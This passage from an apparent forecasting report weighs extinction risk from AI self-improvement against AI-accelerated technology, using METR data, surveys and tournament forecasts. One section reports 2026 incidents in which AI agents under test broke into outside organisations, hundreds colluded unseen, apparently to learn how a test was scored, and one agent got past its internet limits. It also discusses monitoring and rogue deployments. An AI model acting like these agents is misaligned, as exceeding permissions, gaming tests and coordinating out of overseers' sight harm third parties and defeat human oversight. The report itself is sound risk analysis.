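METR's time horizon is the other well-known public measure. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and about every four months in later readings. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR could estimate Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon only as "at least" 16 hours, which is about the most METR can measure without new tasks. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks in a test, the test can't show where its success rate would fall to half. To measure longer time horizons, METR needs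 tasks that take people days or weeks, and it needs people to do those tasks to establish how long they take. The measure has therefore stopped working at the point where it would be most useful for detecting rapid self-improvement.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR avoided some of these problems by using information from inside a company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

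The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explains that this version uses internal as well as public benchmarks, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch's. Anthropic's scores had risen in a straight line until Mythos Preview, which brought at least half a year's normal progress in about two months. Outsiders couldn't tell whether that was a single jump, after which progress would return to its old pace, or the start of a faster trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could still have argued for a single jump. But METR's data included three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training since July, and a single jump no longer fits the data once those models are added.

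The size of the acceleration depends on which models the estimate includes and how the analyst treats the benchmarks.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, with Anthropic's newest unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
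| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points to the last two rows. The 1.4 could mean that Anthropic has sped up more than its competitors, or that part of its recent progress was catching up with them. Either way, 1.9 would be too high for the industry as a whole. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research, but it had still not found a sustained doubling of its pace. Its figures for AI's share of the work had therefore risen much more than its figures for speed.

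METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7 under the main estimate of 1.9, or to about 1.3 under the lower estimate of 1.4. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's main estimate is well above that, but the lower one is not.

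According to Infobae, METR raises further doubts about its own figure. The benchmarks consist of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI tends to improve fastest on such tasks. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Both would make the acceleration look larger than it is. Ramez Naam's finding that AI has improved much more slowly on the messy work inside OpenAI is a reason to take the doubt about benchmarks seriously.

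Anthropic staff gave much higher numbers in informal polls. Those using its best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Both numbers could be right. If people's work takes up 55% of the time needed for a typical advance, and waiting for experiments takes up the other 45%, making people 12 times as productive would only double the speed of progress. But in that case even infinitely productive staff could make progress only 2.2 times as fast, and METR found no sign that a shortage of computing power for experiments was about to hold Anthropic back. The staff were more likely overestimating. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers. In its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR had criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and cited research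 showing that people judge such things badly.

A larger problem is that outsiders can't check METR's conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis within weeks. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. The METR assessment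 is much better than a press release, but it shares this limitation because Anthropic decided what the public could see.

METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says those models had plausibly crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Forecasters should therefore not take a company's silence about a threshold as evidence that its models haven't crossed it.

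### Whether the pace is still rising

There is now fairly good evidence that AI has made AI research faster, at least at one company, but much less evidence that the pace is still rising. An average pace of 1.9 over the year to October 2026 is equally consistent with a pace that jumped to 1.9 and stayed there and one that rose steadily from 1 to 2.8. The following year would bring 1.9 year-equivalents of AI progress in the first case, and 3.7 in the second if the steady rise continued.

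Adding the newest models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, which suggests that those models did better than the previous trend predicted. This is a slight hint that the pace is rising, but the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference could easily be noise.

A lasting doubling of the growth rate of AI capability wouldn't by itself mean that self-improvement had become self-sustaining. In the growth equation for AI, if computing power grows steadily and the returns parameter r is below 1, the growth rate settles at a level proportional to 1/(1 − r). Raising r from 0.4 to 0.7 would halve 1 − r and so double the growth rate, which would then stay at its new level. Another doubling would need r to reach 0.85. Each doubling takes a smaller increase in r than the one before, so a company could go from a modest speed-up to a very large one without much warning, even if r never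 reached 1.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. The rough estimate based on Epoch's index, which put r below 1, supports the same conclusion. METR's finding of a doubling is compatible with both results, because it suggests that r has risen but not that it has passed 1.

METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, and it sees a significant risk of faster acceleration. Its researchers aren't confident about this, because their view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as they learned more. McCandlish notes their conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself, so a shortage of good judgement could still limit progress without showing up in benchmarks.

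thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's projection that, if the trend in Anthropic's automation index continues, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. A September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers is more cautious. Exame's article about it, *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, reports that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. Both projections concern which work AI will do, so they help estimate when rapid self-improvement could start. Whether progress would then keep accelerating needs a separate argument, because other factors, such as the time needed to train each new model, could limit it.

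### What 25 AI researchers said

People who build these systems take the possibility seriously, although the interviews in the best study of their views predate the 2026 measurements. Field interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and many went further and considered it the main driver of AI risk.

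The 20 don't support the self-improvement route over the technology route, given the researchers' reasons. In 18 of the 25 interviews, researchers said automated AI research amplifies every other risk from AI, and one said, "It just speeds up other threat models." Someone who fears that AI will improve itself and then help people build a plague fears deaths that belong to the technology route. In 17 interviews, researchers feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, which applies to both routes.

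The researchers disagreed much more about whether an explosion would follow. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews. The most common constraint, raised in 11 interviews, was computing power. Fifteen researchers distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having them to be harder for AI. One, a PhD student, argued that most ideas are mediocre, a few matter enormously, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart.

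Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. More sceptical participants replied that the companies have to impress investors. METR's results favour the company researchers' view that AI would soon speed up research, but they don't settle whether that speed-up will lead to further speed-ups.

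The study is better evidence about reasons than about numbers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who agreed weren't a random sample. Seven came from a search for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten came through personal contacts and recommendations. People who have chosen to work on a danger are likely to consider it serious. Claude also sorted the interviews into some of the categories, and only one person developed the themes.

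Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that could do AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. The more common prediction has already come true in part, since METR's data include three unreleased models. Forecasters who rely on public benchmarks may therefore detect rapid self-improvement months late.

### Agents that exceeded their permissions in 2026

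Rapid self-improvement leads to extinction only if AI systems then take control, and several incidents in 2026 provide some evidence about that step. The largest was in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They apparently did so mainly to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly.

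These incidents show that agents can go far beyond what their developers allow while pursuing an ordinary task, and that large numbers of them can cooperate without anyone noticing in time. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until a week after the attack ended. Anyone who argues that a takeover is unlikely because people would notice the early stages has to account for that delay.

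The incidents don't show that the agents sought lasting control or could have kept it. OpenAI paused some of its training after it found out about the Hugging Face attack, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. To take over, AI systems would have to survive determined attempts by companies and governments to shut them down, and nothing in 2026 tested whether they could. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a smaller danger that is closer to what the evidence supports. After studying the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR concluded that agents inside those companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

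Monitoring figures are hard to interpret for a related reason. Anthropic says it checks every action by the agents on its main platform before the action takes effect. It examined more than a billion of their decisions in August and found that its monitor had blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Some of those were probably harmless, and the count excludes any harmful actions the monitor missed. People review very little of the agents' work. A second system flags about 100,000 records of it each week, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

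These incidents give some support to Paul Christiano's hope that people would learn from failures in weaker systems, since the failures were visible and the companies changed their procedures. But what they learned in July did not stop another OpenAI agent from getting past the restrictions on its internet access in September. Someone using the three-step model therefore has reason to raise their estimate of the chance of takeover given an explosion, especially if they had assumed that developers could reliably contain their systems. The incidents have little bearing on the chance of an explosion, because an agent can break out of a test without being able to design a better agent.

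## Putting both routes on one timeline

Most of the self-improvement risk falls in the few years after AI takes over AI research, while the technology risk accumulates for as long as people keep making dangerous discoveries. Whether and when the accumulated technology risk exceeds the self-improvement risk depends on the size of each risk and how long dangerous discoveries continue.

### A worked example

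The following illustration and its numbers were invented for this report. The timeline begins in 2027, and every date means the start of that year. The self-improvement route has a 5% chance of causing extinction, which is the middle result of the three-link model, and all of that risk falls between 2035 and 2040. The technology route carries a 0.05% risk of extinction for each year-equivalent of progress. Technology advances at its ordinary speed until 2035, ten times as fast until 2045, and then at its ordinary speed again.

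The eight years to 2035 bring 8 year-equivalents, and the five fast years to 2040 bring another 50. The chance of surviving all 58 is 0.9995⁵⁸, or about 97.1%, so the technology risk by 2040 is 2.9%. The same calculation gives the other figures.

| Horizon | Year-equivalents since 2027 | Self-improvement | Technology | Technology, a tenth of the hazard | Technology, lasting protection from 2060 |
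|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 8 | 0 | 0.4% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 2040 | 58 | 5% | 2.9% | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| 2050 | 113 | 5% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| 2100 | 163 | 5% | 7.8% | 0.8% | 6.0% |
| 2500 | 563 | 5% | 24.5% | 2.8% | 6.0% |

Self-improvement is well ahead in 2040, but technology overtakes it in 2044 and stays ahead. With a tenth of the hazard, technology doesn't catch up until about 2960. Because even a small hazard adds up over time, someone can think AI is unlikely to kill everyone this century and still forecast a considerable risk over a thousand years.

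Nobody knows the hazard from future technologies to within a factor of ten. A forecaster who is unsure which of the two technology columns is more accurate can't say which route is more dangerous by 2100.

If lasting protection arrives in 2060, the technology risk stops rising at 6.0%, which is still more than 5%. Most of that risk comes from the fast decade, so protection that arrives afterwards can't remove it. To keep the technology risk permanently below the self-improvement risk, protection would have to arrive before mid-2044, while discovery was still at ten times its usual speed.

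The technology columns also include danger that people would have faced without AI. At the ordinary speed of progress, the technology risk would have been 3.6% by 2100 and 21.1% by 2500, so AI's acceleration adds 4.2 percentage points by 2100 and only 3.5 by 2500. Under the counterfactual rule, which counts only this added risk, self-improvement is the larger risk at every horizon after 2035. The ranking changes around mid-century only if we count all dangerous technology, including inventions that AI merely brought forward.

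But the example may understate what AI adds, because it assumes that a year-equivalent is equally dangerous at any speed. The exposure formula suggests that a year-equivalent is more dangerous at higher speeds if defences can't keep up with discovery. If each year-equivalent in the fast decade were three times as dangerous, the technology risk by 2050 would be 14.5%, and AI would account for 13.3 points of it. Technology would then be ahead under either rule. Estimating the hazard during the fast decade therefore deserves much more of a forecaster's time than estimating the hazard in the twenty-third century.

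The sudden end of the self-improvement risk in 2040 is also an assumption. People who kept control of the first very capable systems might lose control of later ones, especially if many groups could build them. A remaining risk of 0.01% a year after 2040 would raise the total self-improvement risk by 2500 from 5% to 9.3%.

### Competing risks

Each column in the table gives the risk from one route as if the other didn't exist. But extinction by one route in 2038 would rule out later extinction by the other. Statisticians call such dangers *competing risks*. The chance of surviving both routes until 2100 is 0.95 × 0.922, or 87.6%, so the total risk is 12.4%. Adding 5% and 7.8% would give 12.8%, which is too high because it counts twice the cases in which either route alone would have caused extinction.

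To divide the total risk between the routes, a forecaster has to work out which would cause extinction first. Between 2035 and 2040, the hazard is about 1.03% a year from self-improvement and 0.5% a year from technology, so self-improvement accounts for about two thirds of the risk in those years. After 2040, technology can cause extinction only if people have survived both routes until then.

| Horizon | Self-improvement comes first | Technology comes first | Total |
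|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 4.9% | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 2100 | 4.9% | 7.5% | 12.4% |
| 2500 | 4.9% | 23.4% | 28.3% |

The correction is small because the risk from self-improvement is small. If that risk were 50% instead of 5%, the chance of technology causing extinction by 2500 would fall from 24.5% to 13%, even though the technologies would be just as dangerous. Someone who is very pessimistic about AI takeover may therefore give a low figure for engineered diseases only because they expect AI to kill everyone first. Correcting that figure again would make it too low.

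An AI takeover that people survive affects the technology route more than extinction by AI does, because it is more likely. The middle set of links in the three-link model implies a 20% chance of takeover, and only a quarter of takeovers lead to extinction. If AI systems ran the world, the survivors would have little opportunity to build or misuse dangerous technologies. If takeover ends the technology route whether or not people survive, the chance of extinction by that route before 2500 falls to about 20%.

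### How each route changes the other

The example treats the two routes as independent, but an intelligence explosion would also speed up research in other fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that it would lead to a "technology explosion", followed by an industrial explosion in which robots build factories that build more robots. The dangers it lists include new bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology. It compares living through such a period to being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day while technology advances at its normal pace.

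Suppose there is a 50% chance of an explosion. If it happens, technology advances 18 times as fast during the decade from 2035, and self-improvement carries a 10% risk of extinction. Otherwise, technology advances twice as fast and self-improvement carries no risk. On average, technology still advances ten times as fast and self-improvement still carries a 5% risk. By 2050 the total risk is 18.3% with an explosion and 1.6% without one, which averages to 10%. Treating the routes as independent gives almost the same total, 10.2%.

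The connection matters much more to someone deciding what to do. Preventing the explosion would cut the total from 10% to 1.6%, a drop of 8.4 points, compared with the 5 points listed for self-improvement in the first table. A forecaster who kept the routes separate would undervalue a limit on the speed of AI research.

A superintelligence that people controlled could also reduce the technology risk. It might design vaccines within days, or detect a secret weapons laboratory and help governments close it. If it made people safe as soon as the danger from self-improvement ended in 2040, the technology risk in the example would stop rising at 2.9%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues against relying on this, because some dangers will arrive before such an AI does. Some remedies, such as reforming slow institutions, also have to begin before the intelligence explosion.

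Nielsen thinks many people dismiss the risk of extinction because they find a rogue AI implausible, and therefore overlook the power that even a controlled superintelligence would give its users. A group with a lasting advantage over its rivals could probably suppress dangerous technology everywhere, but it could also become the worldwide dictatorship that Amodei fears.

A disaster before 2035 might stop AI research altogether. If there were a 5% chance that a war or pandemic destroyed the chip industry for good but left survivors, the self-improvement risk would fall from 5% to 4.75%. Survivors would more likely rebuild the industry eventually, in which case the disaster would only postpone the danger. A smaller war could increase the danger. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that conflict between great powers would make cooperation harder and increase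 competition over AI. The risk of war therefore doesn't justify lowering the self-improvement estimate by much.

### The time of perils

The column with lasting protection is a version of the *time of perils* hypothesis, often credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan. According to this hypothesis, technology has made the present unusually dangerous, but the danger will fall to a low level if people survive long enough.

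In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad models the hypothesis as N dangerous centuries, each with the same risk r, followed by a much lower risk in every later century. The chance of reaching safety is (1 − r)^N. If r is 20%, that chance is 64% when the danger lasts two centuries, 11% when it lasts ten and about 1 in 70,000 when it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares this with someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for that person to plan for old age if the danger lasts a weekend, but not if it lasts a year.

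Thorstad mainly asks how much good people do by reducing the risk. In his model, if the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01% a century, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 160 extra centuries of human life. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century. The benefits are therefore enormous only if the period of danger is short and the future after it is extremely safe.

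Thorstad doubts that people have good reasons to expect both. If new technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology could well make the future worse. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds that their accounts give little detail. He considers a country with 5% of the world's people. If countries learned to act as one, it would consider the whole world's safety instead of only its own, so reducing the risk would become at most twenty times as important to it. He thinks this change is far too small to produce the safety that the hypothesis needs.

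Thorstad also criticises the existential risk Kuznets curve, the idea that richer societies will spend enough on safety to reduce the danger. He was responding to an earlier model by Aschenbrenner, and objects that it attributes the risk to consumption, whereas he thinks most of it comes from technology. This objection has less force against the later model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, in which new technology raises the hazard directly. His other objections still apply. Safety research can create new dangers, because a system that can push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. Countries also tend to spend too little on protection that benefits everyone.

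These are good reasons not to assume that the danger will disappear. But a much smaller improvement in safety than Thorstad has in mind would affect the comparison of the two routes up to 2500. In the worked example, the technology risk after 2045 is about 5% a century, and cutting it to 0.01% would take a roughly 500-fold improvement. A twentyfold improvement from 2060 would lower the total risk through 2500 from 24.5% to 7%. So a forecaster could agree with Thorstad that the distant future will never be very safe and still expect the danger to fall enough to change the estimate.

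Two of the replies to Thorstad argue that he takes too little account of AI. He sets aside the possibility that AI might end the period of danger, saying it raises too many questions for one paper. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that a benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over its competitors might neutralise the other risks. It adds that some feared technologies may be impossible. An impossible technology stays impossible every year, so a constant yearly risk describes this uncertainty badly.

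The same reply criticises long-range calculations that use a single hazard rate. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity would have less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the rate is at least ten times too high. If a forecaster considers 0.1% and 0.01% equally likely, the chance of surviving ten thousand years is about 18%, because the lower rate accounts for almost all the futures in which people survive. Averaging the two rates first, to get 0.055%, would give 0.4%.

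The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues that even a small chance of reaching near-zero risk would make preventing extinction extremely valuable. He supposes a 10% chance that such safety is possible and a 10% chance that nothing else would kill everyone first. Together these make preventing one extinction a hundred times less valuable than if safety were certain, but he argues that the remaining value is still enormous. A commenter objects that this relies on a powerful technology that can eliminate the danger from all the others, and that many people don't believe in superintelligence. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, Thorstad gives such arguments the name in his title because they assign a meaningful probability to a bold claim without offering much new evidence for it.

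A small chance of lasting safety can greatly increase the value of the future while barely reducing the probability of extinction. If there is a 10% chance that protection arrives in 2060, the technology risk by 2500 falls only from 24.5% to 22.7%. Even a 50% chance leaves it at about 15%. Someone estimating the probability of extinction therefore needs a much stronger case for lasting safety than Bentham's Bulldog needs for his conclusion.

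Settling space is another proposed source of lasting safety. Thorstad accepts that it would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 per century. In reply, *Space settlement and the time of perils* suggests that distance would make war between planets difficult and pointless, and that some settlers would deliberately cut off contact with everyone else. Only a few such settlements would need to survive. Commenters point out that settlements on hostile planets would be fragile, and that an AI able to kill everyone on Earth could send a probe after the rest, since a spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Space settlement is therefore a better reason to lower the technology estimate for 2500 than the one for 2100, and it should lower the self-improvement estimate very little.

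### Whether earlier AI would shorten the danger

If safe superintelligence would end the other risks, getting it sooner would leave people exposed to them for fewer years, but it would also leave less time to make the AI safe. Two studies have tried to compare these effects.

The first is *Differential Technological Development*, an early calculation by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It uses a survey from a 2008 conference at Oxford, where the median participant gave a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, with 5 points of that from advanced AI. The calculation spreads the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, or about 0.16 points a year. It assumes that if people develop advanced AI safely, all the other risks become negligible.

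Under these assumptions, getting AI five years sooner removes 0.82 percentage points of other risk. To cancel this benefit, the AI risk would have to rise from 5% to about 5.8%, a relative increase of 16%. The calculation doesn't estimate how much the AI risk would rise. For example, if twenty extra years of safety research would halve the AI risk to 2.5%, each year of delay would remove 0.125 points of AI risk but add 0.16 points of other risk, so faster AI would be safer overall. If fifteen years were enough to halve it, the two effects would almost exactly cancel.

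Open Philanthropy concluded that the net effect was unclear, and it had little confidence in the survey. It also warned that the order in which technologies arrive could change the result. For example, if AI arrived in 2050 and molecular manufacturing in 2060, a safe AI would already be there to deal with molecular manufacturing, so developing AI sooner wouldn't reduce that danger. Some weapons might also remain dangerous after AI arrived.

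McAleese makes the opposite case more strongly, although he also assumes that an aligned superintelligence would eliminate the other risks. Like Trammell and Aschenbrenner, he distinguishes state risks from transition risks, which he calls step risks. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would reduce this by about one percentage point. He calls both numbers very uncertain.

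Using Ord's estimates, McAleese calculates that state risks such as nuclear war and asteroids add up to about 0.003% a year. A year's delay would therefore reduce AI risk by about 300 times as much as it would increase state risks. The step risks from engineered pandemics and other new technologies are much larger, at about 8% over the century, compared with Ord's 10% for AI. McAleese considers a "reordering" strategy of building superintelligence first so that it can help people through the other steps, but warns that losing time for alignment research could cancel the benefit or increase the total risk.

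| | Open Philanthropy | McAleese |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Extinction | Existential catastrophe |
| Other risks | 14% from 2015 to 2100 | About 8% this century from step risks, plus 0.003% a year from state risks |
| AI risk removed by a year's delay | 0.125 points, in its example | About 1 point |
| Other risk added by a year's delay | 0.16 points | About 0.08 points, if the step risks are spread evenly |

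The last figure for McAleese is simplified because he doesn't say when the step risks would occur. The two studies' estimates differ by a factor of two on how much other risk a year's delay adds, but by a factor of eight on how much AI risk it removes, so the disagreement is mostly about how useful an extra year of safety research would be. McAleese expects diminishing returns eventually, so even on his figures a delay of centuries would probably be a mistake. He recommends differential technological development, so that people can delay superintelligence without facing other new dangers in the meantime.

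Both calculations leave out the technology route's central claim, that AI speeds up the other dangers before it removes them. Suppose the fast decade in the worked example begins in 2030 instead of 2035, and lasting protection arrives in 2055 instead of 2060. People still go through all 100 year-equivalents of the fast decade and avoid only five ordinary years, so the technology risk falls from 6.0% to 5.7%. If losing five years of preparation raised the self-improvement risk from 5% to just 5.3%, earlier AI would make extinction more likely.

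## Checking the estimates against surveys and forecasting tournaments

An estimate built from hazard rates or a chain of probabilities can be compared with the probabilities that groups of people give when asked directly. The comparison works only if both figures are for the same outcome by the same date. Few surveys distinguish between the risk from faster technological progress and the risk from rapid self-improvement, so most can be used to check only the total.

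A large difference between estimates is most useful when the estimator can trace it to one input. The middle set of links for the self-improvement route gave a 5% chance of extinction. In 2022, a group of forecasters with proven records put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. To get from 5% to 0.38% by changing only the takeover link, the estimator would have to cut it from 40% to 3%. The disagreement would then be about whether people would keep control of AI after an intelligence explosion. If the estimator thinks the forecasters doubted that an explosion would happen, the estimator can do the same calculation for that link.

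### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 0.38% comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions, and the rest were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Participants made their own forecasts, then debated them in teams and revised them. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

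The tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. This is slightly wider than the definition used here, but the difference is probably small, since by Rodriguez's estimate so few survivors would probably die out anyway. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. A summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute gives these medians (middle answers) for 2100:

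| Cause and group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, according to AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI, according to superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens, superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Any cause, superforecasters | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

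The last column is a rough calculation, because dividing one median by another doesn't give any particular person's view. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. An AI that meant to kill everyone could keep trying after a first catastrophe, whereas the superforecasters apparently thought, as RAND later did, that nuclear weapons would leave survivors.

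The figures for pathogens deserve less weight than the others. The institute left those questions out of the tournament because its funders worried that a public debate would spread dangerous ideas. It asked the questions only once, in a survey afterwards. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, 3.3% over a century, is 330 times the superforecasters' 0.01%. His estimate covers any existential catastrophe and runs to 2120, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap.

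Superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from any cause was 1%, but their medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters add up to about 0.47%. Medians for individual causes needn't add up to the median for the total, which the institute asked for separately. Still, the gap of about half a percentage point may partly reflect dangers that nobody listed, so it is one of the few outside checks on an allowance for unknown inventions. It suggests that the allowance should be at most about that large.

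The worked example for the technology route gave a 7.8% chance of extinction by 2100. That is well above the superforecasters' 1% for all causes combined, and above the 6% from the tournament's experts. With a tenth of the hazard, the example gave 0.8%, which is much easier to reconcile with both forecasts. A forecaster could defend the higher figure by arguing that people in 2022 hadn't allowed for a tenfold acceleration in research, but that acceleration would have to account for most of the 7.8%.

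The 6% and 1% estimates for all causes are easy to confuse with those for AI alone. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, first gives them correctly as totals but later quotes them as the figures for AI.

### Which deaths counted as caused by AI

Tournament participants estimated the probability that AI "will cause" extinction, and they had a wide range of causes in mind. In the arguments Hadshar collected, some teams described an AI that redesigned itself until nobody could control it, which is the self-improvement route. Others described armed forces that trusted AI too much and accidentally started a nuclear war, or people using limited AI systems to work with dangerous pathogens. Those deaths belong to the technology route, or to the separate line for wars fought with existing weapons.

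Forecasters could therefore have counted an AI-designed virus released by terrorists under AI, under engineered pathogens, or under both. Anyone who compares 0.38% for AI with 0.01% for pathogens and concludes that self-improvement is 38 times as dangerous is assuming that every forecaster counted such a virus only under pathogens, which the teams' arguments make unlikely.

The main argument against extinction was that killing everyone would be extremely hard. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that about ten thousand people belong to uncontacted groups that don't depend on the rest of civilisation. An AI might have no reason to hunt them down, just as it would have no reason to exterminate raccoons. This argument applies to both routes, but it is weaker against an AI whose industry made the Earth uninhabitable, because the AI could then kill people in remote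 places without looking for them.

A follow-up survey asked participants to assume that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. It then asked about human extinction without saying that AI had to cause it, and the superforecasters who answered gave 1%. They had earlier given 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, and Hadshar describes the change as more than quadrupling their forecast for AI. The increase could come entirely from the change in wording, because superforecasters had already given 1% for extinction from any cause.

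The answers for later dates are more informative because the wording stayed the same. Superforecasters estimated that if AGI arrived by 2070, the chance of extinction would be 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while experts estimated 6% and 7%. The experts' estimate rises little after 2100, as it would if the danger came mainly from a brief transition, whereas most of the risk in the superforecasters' estimate comes after 2100. This difference in timing doesn't show which causes either group expected.

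### How the forecasts have fared

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. The participants had expected much slower progress in AI than occurred.

| Result that AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
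| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups predicted the Olympiad result too late. The superforecasters' median date was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. But both overestimated progress in green technology. They expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Two technologies are a small sample, but the errors fit the evidence that AI's ability on tests can rise quickly while progress that needs new industrial equipment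 stays slow.

These results are a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI, and therefore their very low estimates of extinction risk from AI over the next few decades, such as 0.0001% (one in a million) by 2030. They are a weaker reason to distrust the estimate for 2100. That estimate also depends on whether AI would turn against people and whether anyone would survive, which forecasters could judge correctly even if they were badly wrong about a mathematics test.

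Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group did better than a simple rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The track record therefore doesn't show whether 0.38% or 3% is closer to the truth.

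The tournament scored people on how well they predicted one another's answers, to try to reward good long-range forecasts without waiting until 2100. The superforecasters who did this best gave AI extinction a median probability of 0.088%, and the best experts, of whom there were only five, gave 0.24%. Hadshar warns that superforecasters are a small community and have talked to one another a lot. Their success at predicting each other's answers may therefore not mean that their own forecasts about AI were better.

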